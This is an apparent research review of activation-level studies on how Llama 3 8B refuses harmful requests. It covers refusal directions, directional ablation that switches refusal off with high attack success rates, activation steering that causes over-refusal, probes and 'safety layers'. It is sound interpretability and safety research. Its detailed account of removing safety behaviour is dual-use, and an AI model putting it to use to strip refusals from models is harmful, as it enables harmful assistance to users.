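# Where refusal is localised in Llama 3 8B: evidence from activation-level studies

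## Llama 3 8B, its safety training, and how its activations are read

Llama 3 8B Instruct, or Llama 3 8B for short, is a chat model, a language model that replies to users' requests. It has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta (2024) released it on 18 April 2024 with the post *Introducing Meta Llama 3*, alongside a larger version with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it to help with most requests and to refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked it for an article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. It replied, "I cannot create content that defames a U.S. president or any individual."

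Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the model's weights. Researchers can therefore record its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing a reply, and change them partway through to see how the reply changes. Several groups have used this access to study where in the network refusal arises. If refusal depends on one small part of the network, anyone with the weights can disable it easily, and developers who want more robust refusals know what to reinforce. The model dates from 2024 and Meta has since released newer ones, so findings about it are not evidence about current frontier systems.

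### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and many later papers on refusal study that model instead of Llama 3 8B. The two are easy to confuse, partly because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports results only for Llama 3.1 but calls those models "Llama 3" throughout.

The April model can process about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta intended it for English. The July model can process up to 128,000, works in several languages and can call external tools. Both have 32 layers, but their weights differ, so a direction or attention head that matters for refusal in one has to be checked again in the other.

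Meta also published a base version of each model, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Researchers can compare the base and Instruct versions of a model to look for what the assistant training changed.

### How Meta trained the model to refuse

Meta's model card for Llama 3, the document that accompanies the weights, only outlines the training. Meta first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies steer the training. The card reports over 10 million human-annotated examples and describes efforts to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, a common complaint about Llama 2, the previous generation.

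Meta's launch post is a little more specific. It lists four methods:

- supervised fine-tuning;
- rejection sampling, which draws several replies to a prompt and keeps the best;
- proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.

Human experts and automated tools also wrote adversarial prompts to draw out bad replies, and Meta used the results to guide the safety training. The European Open Source AI Index found no peer-reviewed paper for Llama 3 Instruct and judged that its model card gives "the absolute minimum of detail".

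All the more detailed information about safety training comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which describes Llama 3.1. The safety team collected adversarial prompts, which the model should refuse, and "borderline" prompts, which look similar but deserve an answer, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The team mixed both kinds into the supervised data and then into the preference pairs for DPO. It tracked how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless prompt. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. The 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B models to reach comparable safety, and the team found the two errors harder to balance in smaller models.

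The team also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older safety data to fit it. If Meta did something similar for the April model, that could partly explain why its refusals open so uniformly, but no document confirms it.

The Llama 3 launch post says that preference training used both PPO and DPO, but the later paper describes only DPO. According to the paper, the team also tried PPO-style methods and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. The paper's modelling section describes the 405-billion-parameter model unless it notes otherwise, so a study that cites this recipe to explain a quirk of Llama 3 8B assumes that the 8B model was trained the same way as a later, much larger one.

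### Inside the network

Llama 3 8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes these vectors through 32 layers. The running vector for one token is that token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, which leaves out normalisation and the encoding of word order, layer *l* does this to the vector *x* of token *i*:

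$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first step in each layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer has 32 attention heads, or 1,024 in the whole network. A head working on token *i* assigns weights only to that token and earlier ones, then takes in a weighted mix of their contents. Groups of four heads share the same keys (used to calculate the weights) and values (the contents being mixed), so the heads are not wholly separate.

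The second step in each layer is the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each MLP has 14,336 internal units, or neurons, for a total of about 459,000 across all layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

Each activation is identified by its layer and token. A 100-token prompt has 3,200 residual-stream vectors, counting one per token at the start of each of the 32 layers. Each vector has 4,096 dimensions. Researchers often look for a direction in this space, represented by a fixed unit vector *r*, and use the dot product *r*·*x* to measure how far an activation *x* extends along it. A direction is called a refusal direction if removing it from the activations reduces refusal and adding it causes refusal. Layer numbering can differ between papers.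 Arditi and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth layer.

The tokens just before the reply get most of the attention in this research. A chat model never receives the user's words bare. Software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed frame that marks who is speaking, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, a release note from the site that hosts the weights, tells users to reproduce that frame exactly. In Llama 3's template, five tokens stand between the request and the reply:

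1. a marker that ends the user's turn;
2. a marker that opens a header;
3. the word "assistant";
4. a marker that closes the header;
5. a double line break.

These are the post-instruction tokens, and papers often number them backwards, from −5 for the end-of-turn marker to −1 for the line break.

The five template tokens are useful because they never change. The vector for the end-of-turn marker starts out identical for every request, so any difference there at a later layer must have come from earlier tokens through attention. Separate findings about the end-of-turn marker and the final token depend on this. The training setup gives another reason to treat the five positions separately. For Llama 3.1, at least, Meta computed the loss on supervised examples only over the tokens of the reply. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the last template token, so the loss directly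 affects the activations there. Training could shape the activations at the other four positions only through later tokens that attend to them.

### Counting refusals

Showing that refusal has weakened requires a way to count refusals, and the choice of method affects the result. Phrase matching takes the least compute. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". They also use Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta released with Llama 3, to label each reply safe or unsafe.

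Phrase matching and the safety judge can disagree. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 70B and asked it for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. The altered model answered that no such evidence exists and explained why the Earth is round. Phrase matching found no refusal, so a study that relied on it would record a successful jailbreak. The judge found nothing unsafe, so a study that counted harmful replies would record a failure, which is surely nearer the truth. Phrase matching can also miss a successful jailbreak. An altered version of Qwen 72B, a chat model from Alibaba, opened with a stock refusal but then supplied the harmful outline.

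A judge can miss some kinds of harmful reply. The instructions that Arditi and colleagues gave Llama Guard 2 list eleven categories of unsafe content but omit disinformation, which is one of the ten categories of harmful request in their test set. Llama Guard 2 might therefore classify a reply that supplies disinformation as safe. Other studies use other judges, and the choice of judge affects the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model complied.

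There is also a shortcut that needs no reply at all. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model family opens its refusals with a handful of words. For Llama 3 the opening is "I cannot", so they take the probability *P* that the first token of the reply is "I" and compute

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A value above zero means that the model is more likely than not to start with "I". Each test needs only one pass through the network, so it is practical to test hundreds of candidate interventions. But the measure is crude. It would classify the altered Llama 3 70B's flat-Earth answer as a refusal because it began with "I'm happy to help!"

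### The standard prompts

Most studies draw on the same few prompt sets. Harmful requests come from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023 with their work on adversarial suffixes, strings of odd-looking text that get a model to comply. HarmBench comes with its own judge, and its test set has 159 "standard" requests, which exclude those that need extra context or concern copyright. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, from malware to physical harm. The harmless prompts usually come from Alpaca, a Stanford set of everyday instructions, such as putting a sentence into the negative or drafting a speech. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), is useful for measuring over-refusal because most of its questions are safe but sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

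These studies use small samples. With 100 prompts, a refusal rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two methods may well be noise.

A bigger worry is that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harmfulness. A request for a phishing scam and a request to rewrite a sentence also differ in topic, tone and vocabulary, and a direction that separates the two groups could reflect any of these. Arditi and colleagues also removed harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse, from their validation and test data. This is reasonable if the goal is to switch refusal on and off, but it makes the harmful prompts and the refused prompts nearly the same set. The filtered data therefore can't show whether a direction tracks the harm in a request or the model's coming refusal.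 They acknowledge that "refusal direction" is a functional label and that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

### Four meanings of "localised"

Papers that locate refusal somewhere in a network can mean four different things:

- a property can be read at a place;
- changing that place changes behaviour;
- a component there writes the signal;
- training changed the weights there.

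A finding of one kind does not imply any of the others.

To test whether a property such as harmfulness can be read at a given layer and token, researchers collect activations there for harmful and harmless prompts and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell them apart. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit probing with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 8 contributes stays readable at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. A probe can therefore succeed across a wide band of layers even if the relevant computation took place in just one of them.

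Interventions come closer to showing that the model uses a direction. Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. The more layers and tokens an intervention changes, the less precisely it can locate refusal. Arditi and colleagues remove their direction at every layer and every token, so a drop in refusals is evidence that the direction matters but gives little evidence about which layer or token mattered. They add the direction at only one layer, but still at all tokens.

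An intervention can also stop refusals merely by blocking the words that express them. If the model is prevented from producing the word "I", it can no longer say "I cannot", even if everything that led up to the refusal is intact. To avoid this, Arditi and colleagues exclude candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers, where activations are closely tied to the choice of specific words.

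Asking which component writes the signal is a question of bookkeeping. The final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers added, so its extent along a direction *r* splits into a sum:

$$r \cdot x^{(33)} = r \cdot x^{(1)} + \sum_{l=1}^{32} r \cdot \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{32} r \cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$$

The attention terms split further, into one term per head. Researchers can then rank heads and MLP layers by how much each adds along *r*, a method known as direct feature attribution. A high-ranking component may not be the one that computed that the request was harmful, since a head may only copy what an earlier MLP layer computed at another token. Removing the component may not stop refusal either, because others may compensate. The ranking also depends on having picked the right *r*.

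Comparing weights before and after training shows where training changed the model, which need not be where the model computes refusal. If training alters an early layer but not a later attention head, the head still receives different input and may begin to write a refusal signal. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. Arditi and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model to be less toxic and found that scaling a small number of MLP weights was enough to undo the effect.

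## Interventions on a single direction

The best-known interventions on refusal come from Arditi and colleagues, who argue that intervening on a single direction in the residual stream is enough to switch refusal off and on. They tested this on thirteen chat models, including Llama 3 8B, and presented the results at NeurIPS 2024.

### Finding the direction

The method starts with 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench and similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues ran the model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each layer *l* and token *i*, they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts to get μ and over the harmless prompts to get ν. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

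$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The result is a difference-in-means vector. It points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them.

A toy example with three dimensions instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts have an average activation of (4, 3, 1) and the harmless prompts (1, −1, 1). The difference is *r* = (3, 4, 0), where the third entry is zero because both groups have the same average there. Dividing *r* by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a vector of length one, *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

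Averaging over many prompts cancels the peculiarities of individual prompts, but not consistent differences in topic between the harmful and harmless groups. The project *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* addressed this with 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible except in intent. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about causing an allergic reaction through a meal and the harmless one is about cooking safely for someone with allergies.

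### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation removes whatever an activation *x* has along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Take the toy activation (5, 5, 2) and the direction *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation's component along *r̂* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The new activation has zero component along *r̂*, and its third number is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, including the tokens the model generated in its reply. Within each layer, they ablated once before the attention step and once before the MLP, so that neither step received any input along *r̂*.

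Activation addition is meant to do the opposite. It adds the full vector *r*, with its original length, to the activations at the layer it came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

In the toy example, adding (3, 4, 0) to the average harmless activation (1, −1, 1) gives the average harmful activation (4, 3, 1). The vector's length is therefore a natural size for the intervention, because adding the vector unscaled moves a typical harmless prompt's activation to that of a typical harmful prompt at the same layer and token.

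Subtracting *r* might also weaken refusal, but it would change activations on harmless prompts far more than ablation does. The team found that most harmless prompts have a component close to zero along the direction, while harmful prompts have a large positive one. In the toy example, the averages are −0.2 for harmless prompts and 4.8 for harmful ones. Ablation sets both to zero, which barely changes the harmless average but greatly reduces the harmful one. Subtracting *r* would push the harmless average to −5.2, further from zero than the original harmful average. The model may never have produced such an activation in training, and its replies to ordinary requests could suffer.

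### Choosing one vector out of 160

Five template tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidate vectors for Llama 3 8B. Arditi and colleagues compared them on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, using three scores:

- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while they ablate the candidate's direction. A low value means that the model has become unlikely to open with a refusal.
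- The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts while they add the candidate. A high value means that the model has become likely to open with a refusal.
- The KL score measures how much ablation disturbs the model on harmless prompts, where ideally it would change nothing.

The KL score takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the unaltered model gives each possible next token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the altered model gives it *q*(*t*), the divergence is

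$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL score is zero if the two distributions are identical. Arditi and colleagues calculated it for the first token of the reply and averaged it over the prompts. They then chose the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that had an induce score above zero, had a KL score below 0.1 and did not come from the last fifth of the layers.

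For Llama 3 8B, this procedure selected the vector from layer 12 at token −5, the end-of-turn marker. The refusal metric is the log-odds that the reply starts with "I", so the vector's bypass score of −9.715 corresponds to a probability of about 0.006 per cent, and its induce score of 7.681 to 99.95 per cent. Both scores are averages of log-odds, so these percentages describe a typical prompt, not the average probability over all prompts.

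The KL score was 0.064, a small disturbance, though perhaps not as small as it sounds. If a model gave two opening words equal probability, a shift to odds of about two to one would produce roughly the same divergence. Such a shift need not make the reply worse, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

A vector from another token position also worked. In preliminary work in April 2024, the same team took its Llama 3 8B vector from the same layer, 12, but at token −1, the line break just before the reply. The selection procedure returns only the best candidate, and others may have performed nearly as well.

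### The effect on replies

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction on prompts that had not been used to find it. They gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had it write replies of up to 512 tokens. Without any intervention, 95 replies contained a refusal phrase and Llama Guard 2 judged 97 safe. After ablation, one reply contained a refusal phrase and Llama Guard 2 judged 15 safe.

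The drop in refusals is far too large to be sampling noise. At least 14 of the altered model's replies contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. Some may have been disinformation, which the judge could miss and which ten of the 100 requests asked for. Others may have been harmless answers. The attack success rate of 85 per cent is therefore only an estimate of how often the model gave real help with a harmful request.

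In the opposite test, adding the vector while the model answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions caused it to start refusing them. Gemma 7B, a chat model from Google, declined to list five books about machine learning when its own vector was added, because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Adding such a vector doesn't make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the steering experiments of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal of harmless ones rose together.

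Removing any direction might weaken refusal simply by damaging the model. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, tested this in a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the difference-in-means direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, but ablating a random direction did not. This control is useful but weak, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Removing it should therefore have very little effect on any behaviour. A stronger control would be to remove a direction that separates two other kinds of prompt just as strongly, such as questions about cooking and questions about history.

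### Side effects

If the direction carried much more than refusal, removing it should also make the model worse at other tasks. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights, then gave the altered models standard tests. Scores hardly changed on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The altered models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

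Ablating the direction consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common false beliefs. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these subjects are close to the ones on which the models tend to refuse. That seems plausible, since a model that complies with more dubious requests may also accept more dubious premises. The lower scores also mean that ablation has some effect on answers to questions that are not themselves harmful.

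*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a separate check of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 65.7 per cent unaltered, 66.2 per cent with its refusal direction ablated, and 65.9 per cent with a random direction ablated. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. The model had to answer with only a letter, within a four-token limit, so the test could not detect damage to longer replies.

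### Why this doesn't place refusal at layer 12

Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal vector at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B but ablated its direction at all 32 layers, so the drop in refusals does not show that refusal is determined at layer 12. The model could equally be using the direction at layer 13, at layer 25 or at several layers in turn.

In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, a layer's activation is taken at the start of that layer. The vector labelled layer 12 therefore reflects what layers 0 to 11 added to the residual stream, and layer 12 can't have contributed to it.

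The selection procedure could favour a middle layer for reasons largely unrelated to where the decision happens. In early layers, the model may not yet represent what the request is about, so the difference between the two averages would mostly reflect vocabulary. In late layers, the difference may also reflect the choice of particular words. A middle layer would then give the cleanest copy of a signal that other layers produce and use. Arditi and colleagues describe their extraction method as a set of heuristics that is probably not the best possible, and present the result as proof that such a direction exists.

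Ablating the direction at only some layers can show more precisely where refusal is localised. In informal follow-up tests on Qwen 1.8B, the same team found that ablating it only at layers 14 to 17 was about as effective as ablating it everywhere, while ablation that began after layer 17 had little effect. This suggests that some layers in that band of Qwen 1.8B read the direction and pass the result on in another form. In similar tests on other Qwen models, another researcher had to ablate the direction at seven or more layers to match the full effect. These results can't be applied to Llama 3 8B by matching layer numbers, but the same test could be run on it.

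Even the best layer for extraction is uncertain. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, a small single-author project, compared directions from different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and scored the model's compliance after ablating each one. The direction from layer 9 gave an average compliance of 0.795, against 0.570 for layer 11, 0.335 for layer 10 and 0.300 for layer 12. The author infers that refusal is determined early, near layer 9, and that later layers carry the result forward. This inference has the same gap as the one about layer 12, because a direction can be easy to extract at one layer and affect refusal at another. The uneven ranking is another reason for caution, since it would be odd for layer 11 to give a much more effective direction than layer 10 if refusal were determined near layer 9.

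### The layer-skipping replication

In July 2026 a researcher working alone repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and added a test of individual layers. The researcher used 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts and found a separate difference-in-means direction for each layer, always at the end-of-turn marker. In an initial comparison of single layers, layer 12 had the strongest effect. The researcher then ran three versions of ablation on 100 JailbreakBench requests:

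| Directions removed | Attack success rate | Average refusal score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Leaving layer 12 unmodified did not change the success rate. The researcher concluded that the model handles refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary for it.

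The result doesn't establish redundancy, because later ablations remove whatever layer 12 carried. Suppose layer 12 is the only source of the refusal signal. When the researcher skips the ablation at layer 12, the signal passes into layer 13, where the next ablation removes it, so layers 14 to 31 receive none of it. If twenty layers each write a share of the signal instead, the ablations remove those shares too, and the last layers again receive none of it. Both cases should produce a success rate near 97 per cent, so the test can't distinguish a single source from twenty.

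The argument assumes that neighbouring layers have similar directions. If layer 13's direction were very different from layer 12's, removing it would leave much of the signal in place. *Refusal Structure Across Models* found that the directions in Llama 3.1 8B are almost parallel from about layer 15 onwards, so even a signal that survived layer 13 would probably not have lasted long. The experiment shows that the model doesn't refuse when the signal gets through at one layer and disappears soon after. A proper test of redundancy would ablate the direction at one layer, leave all later layers alone, and check whether they rebuild it.

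The refusal scores in the table vary more than the success rates. If the scores are log-odds like those of Arditi and colleagues, −3.67 means a typical reply has about a 2.5 per cent chance of opening like a refusal, and −0.98 means about 27 per cent. The success rates can still be nearly equal because the researcher always let the model choose its most probable next token, and a refusal with a probability of 27 per cent is usually not the most probable option. Using one direction everywhere thus seems to suppress refusal more thoroughly than using 32 slightly different ones, which fits the single-direction account at least as well as redundancy.

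The scoring was also rough. The researcher counted refusals by keywords, then read the replies that the keywords had flagged. In the first two versions, all three flagged replies were false alarms. One of them opened by saying that the importance of proper waste disposal "cannot be overstated". The keywords also flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless prompts before any intervention, and none was a real refusal. No separate judge checked whether the unflagged replies were harmful or useful.

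Still, the replication supports the basic finding in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researcher added layer 12's vector at its original length, the model refused 99 of 100 harmless requests in coherent sentences. A rescaled version made it repeat "prohibited" for the whole reply, whatever the request. This is a small, unreviewed project on one model, and its success rates for the three versions are too close to rank them.

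### Adding the direction early or late

If a refusal signal at layer 12 or 14 settled the matter, adding the direction there should cause refusal whatever happens later. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a case where it doesn't. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and first extracted a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting prompts that tell the model to be compliant with prompts that tell it the opposite. They added this direction at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful prompts. Then they combined it with other interventions:

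| Intervention on Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 97.4% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
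| Persona direction added at layer 20, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal early and that the persona direction blocks its expression in late layers. They had already checked that adding the refusal direction at an early layer makes the model refuse harmless prompts, so its failure here suggests that later layers can override the signal. The two directions are also nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.18), so the persona direction doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction, although some cancellation is possible because Zhong and Li added the persona direction at three times a reference length.

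The evidence for a special band of late layers is weaker than it looks. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20, so removing it at the same layer undoes the intervention. Removing it at layer 18 left refusal at 1.9 per cent because the direction had not yet been added. The results from layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removing the direction at layer 22 restored most refusals, but removing it at layer 24 restored only half, presumably because the layers in between had moved part of its influence into other directions.

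The failure at layer 14 may also have another explanation. With both directions added, 95.8 per cent of the replies counted as neither refusals nor gibberish, but they scored very low on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a reply is for a harmful purpose. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may have caused a separate kind of failure. If so, the missing refusals could be due partly to damaged output, not just to a block in later layers. Their experiment makes it likely that refusal depends on late layers as well as middle ones, but it doesn't locate the boundary between computing a refusal and expressing it.

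### What the direction might represent

None of these experiments establishes what the model uses the direction for. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about its meaning, and their results fit two accounts. The direction may represent how harmful the request is, in which case the rest of the network would process a harmful request as harmless after ablation and a harmless one as harmful after addition. Alternatively, it may represent a decision to refuse. Ablation would then leave the model's assessment of the request intact but stop the model from acting on it.

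Gemma's strange refusal to recommend books doesn't show whether the intervention made the model treat the request as harmful or pushed it straight into refusing. The first would naturally produce a refusal that describes the request as harmful, but the second might too, since the refusals in the model's training data usually came with such a reason. The direction also may not be unique, as later searches have found sets of directions, known as concept cones, that control refusal.

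The two accounts make different predictions only for harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. The first kind should have a high component along a harmfulness direction and a low component along a refusal direction, and the second kind should show the reverse. Deciding between the accounts therefore requires prompts of both kinds and a closer look at what the model represents at each token.

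## Reading activations by layer and token

Whether a direction represents harm or refusal is partly a question of what researchers can read from activations. The usual tool is a probe, most often logistic regression. Given an activation *x*, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for one group of prompts, such as those the model refuses, and close to 0 for the other. Clustering is a simpler method in which researchers average each group's activations and check which average a new activation is closer to.

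Success with either method shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A recent experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives an idea of how much presence and use can differ.

### A direction that predicts refusal but hardly controls it

In *EmoRSS*, a study of how emotional wording affects refusal, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model would refuse a request. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the last template token, the best probe was at layer 22, with an AUC of 0.998.

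That result is less impressive than it looks, because harmfulness alone predicts refusal very well. In the validation half of the data, the model refused every harmful request and 17.2 per cent of the harmless ones. If it behaved the same way on the requests used for probing, half of which were harmful, a probe that detected only harm would have an AUC of about 0.93.

Miao and colleagues then moved the activations at layer 22 along the probe's direction by one standard deviation. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2 to 24.0 per cent, and the opposite move cut them to 6.3 per cent. The same two moves along a random direction gave 15.6 and 11.5 per cent. The probe's direction had some effect, but a random one produced about half of the fall. In Qwen3 8B, a newer Alibaba model, the probe's AUC was 0.990, but its direction had no more effect than a random one.

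The push of one standard deviation was fairly small. When two groups are similar in size and well separated, that is roughly half the distance between them, whereas Arditi and colleagues' activation addition covers the whole distance. Layer 22 is also late, so few layers remain to act on the change. Even so, pushing along a direction that predicts refusal almost perfectly had very little effect on refusal.

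### Where harmful and harmless prompts separate

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where Llama 3 8B begins to process harmful and harmless prompts differently. They used only the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the template and starts out identical for every request.

At each layer, they measured the angle between the activations of two randomly chosen harmless prompts, and the angle between those of a harmless and a harmful prompt. The gap between the two angles, averaged over many random draws, shows how much more the model separates prompts that differ in harmfulness than prompts that merely differ in content:

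$$\text{gap} = \text{average}\big[\angle(\text{harmless}, \text{harmful}) - \angle(\text{harmless}, \text{harmless}')\big]$$

In Llama 3 8B the gap was almost zero in the first few layers. It widened quickly in the middle of the network and then levelled off. Li and colleagues call the layers where this happens "safety layers". They found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B and in two small models from Google and Microsoft.

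Li and colleagues' layer numbers need converting before they can be compared with Arditi and colleagues'. Both papers number the layers from zero, but Arditi and colleagues read each activation before the layer, while Li and colleagues read it after. Arditi and colleagues' layer 12 is therefore the activation after twelve layers have added their output, and Li and colleagues' layer 7 is layer 8 in Arditi and colleagues' convention.

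To check that the layers mattered, Li and colleagues strengthened layers 7 to 12 by multiplying their weights by 1.2. In the common convention, the output of these layers appears in the activations at layers 8 to 13. The number of harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9. The boundaries of the range are not sharp, since moving them changed the count very little, and Li and colleagues used over-refusal as a more sensitive measure. Scaling whole layers also amplifies everything else they do, so a model that refuses more afterwards may have become more cautious in general without getting better at recognising harm.

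Li and colleagues wrapped every request in a general-purpose template from the Alpaca project, regardless of the model. Their experiment did not include Llama 3's own five template tokens, so its results apply to the end of Llama 3's template only by analogy.

The angle is also a coarse measure. Suppose activations have two dimensions and are (100, 1) for harmful prompts and (100, −1) for harmless ones. The angle between them is about 1.1 degrees because the shared first number is so much larger than the second, yet a probe could separate the groups perfectly by the sign of the second number. A small gap in the early layers therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing there. Li and colleagues also find no noticeable gap at any layer in the base version of Llama 3 8B, and they take this as evidence that safety training created the safety layers. But even without a noticeable gap,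 the base model could contain the same distinction in a less prominent form, or at the tokens of the request itself, since nothing has trained it to gather such information at the end of a template.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) summarises work by Zhou and colleagues that places the separation in earlier layers. According to this summary, models distinguish malicious inputs in early layers, link them with emotional associations in middle layers and then turn these associations into stylised refusals. This may not contradict Li and colleagues, because a difference could well be detectable several layers before it is large enough to change the angle.

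### The end of the request and the end of the template

These results leave open what the separated activations represent. Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so a layer that separates the two standard prompt sets might reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish the two in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token of the template. In Llama 3 8B these are positions −6 and −1, with the other four template tokens in between.

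They chose these positions because of a simple observation. When they deleted the post-instruction tokens, so that the reply had to start straight after the request, the models refused fewer harmful AdvBench requests:

| Model | Refusal rate with post-instruction tokens | Without them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed these tokens. This can only partly explain refusal in Llama 3 8B, which still refused well over half of the requests when the tokens were deleted. Deleting them also removes every sign that the user has finished and that the assistant should reply. The model might then continue writing the user's message, and a count based on refusal phrases would record this as a failure to refuse. Some replies did comply,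 at least in Llama 2, which wrote a fake news article about a political candidate.

The main test uses the two kinds of prompt on which harmfulness and refusal come apart: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. For each layer and token position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and those of accepted harmless prompts. These two averages are the cluster centres. They then scored every other activation *h* by its cosine similarity to each:

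$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the centre of the refused harmful prompts. If its cosine similarities are 0.80 and 0.74, for example, the score is 0.06. The prompts on which the model "misbehaves" should then fall on opposite sides, depending on what the position encodes:

| Prompt | If the position encodes harmfulness | If it encodes refusal |
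|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | *s* above 0 | *s* below 0 |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | *s* below 0 | *s* above 0 |

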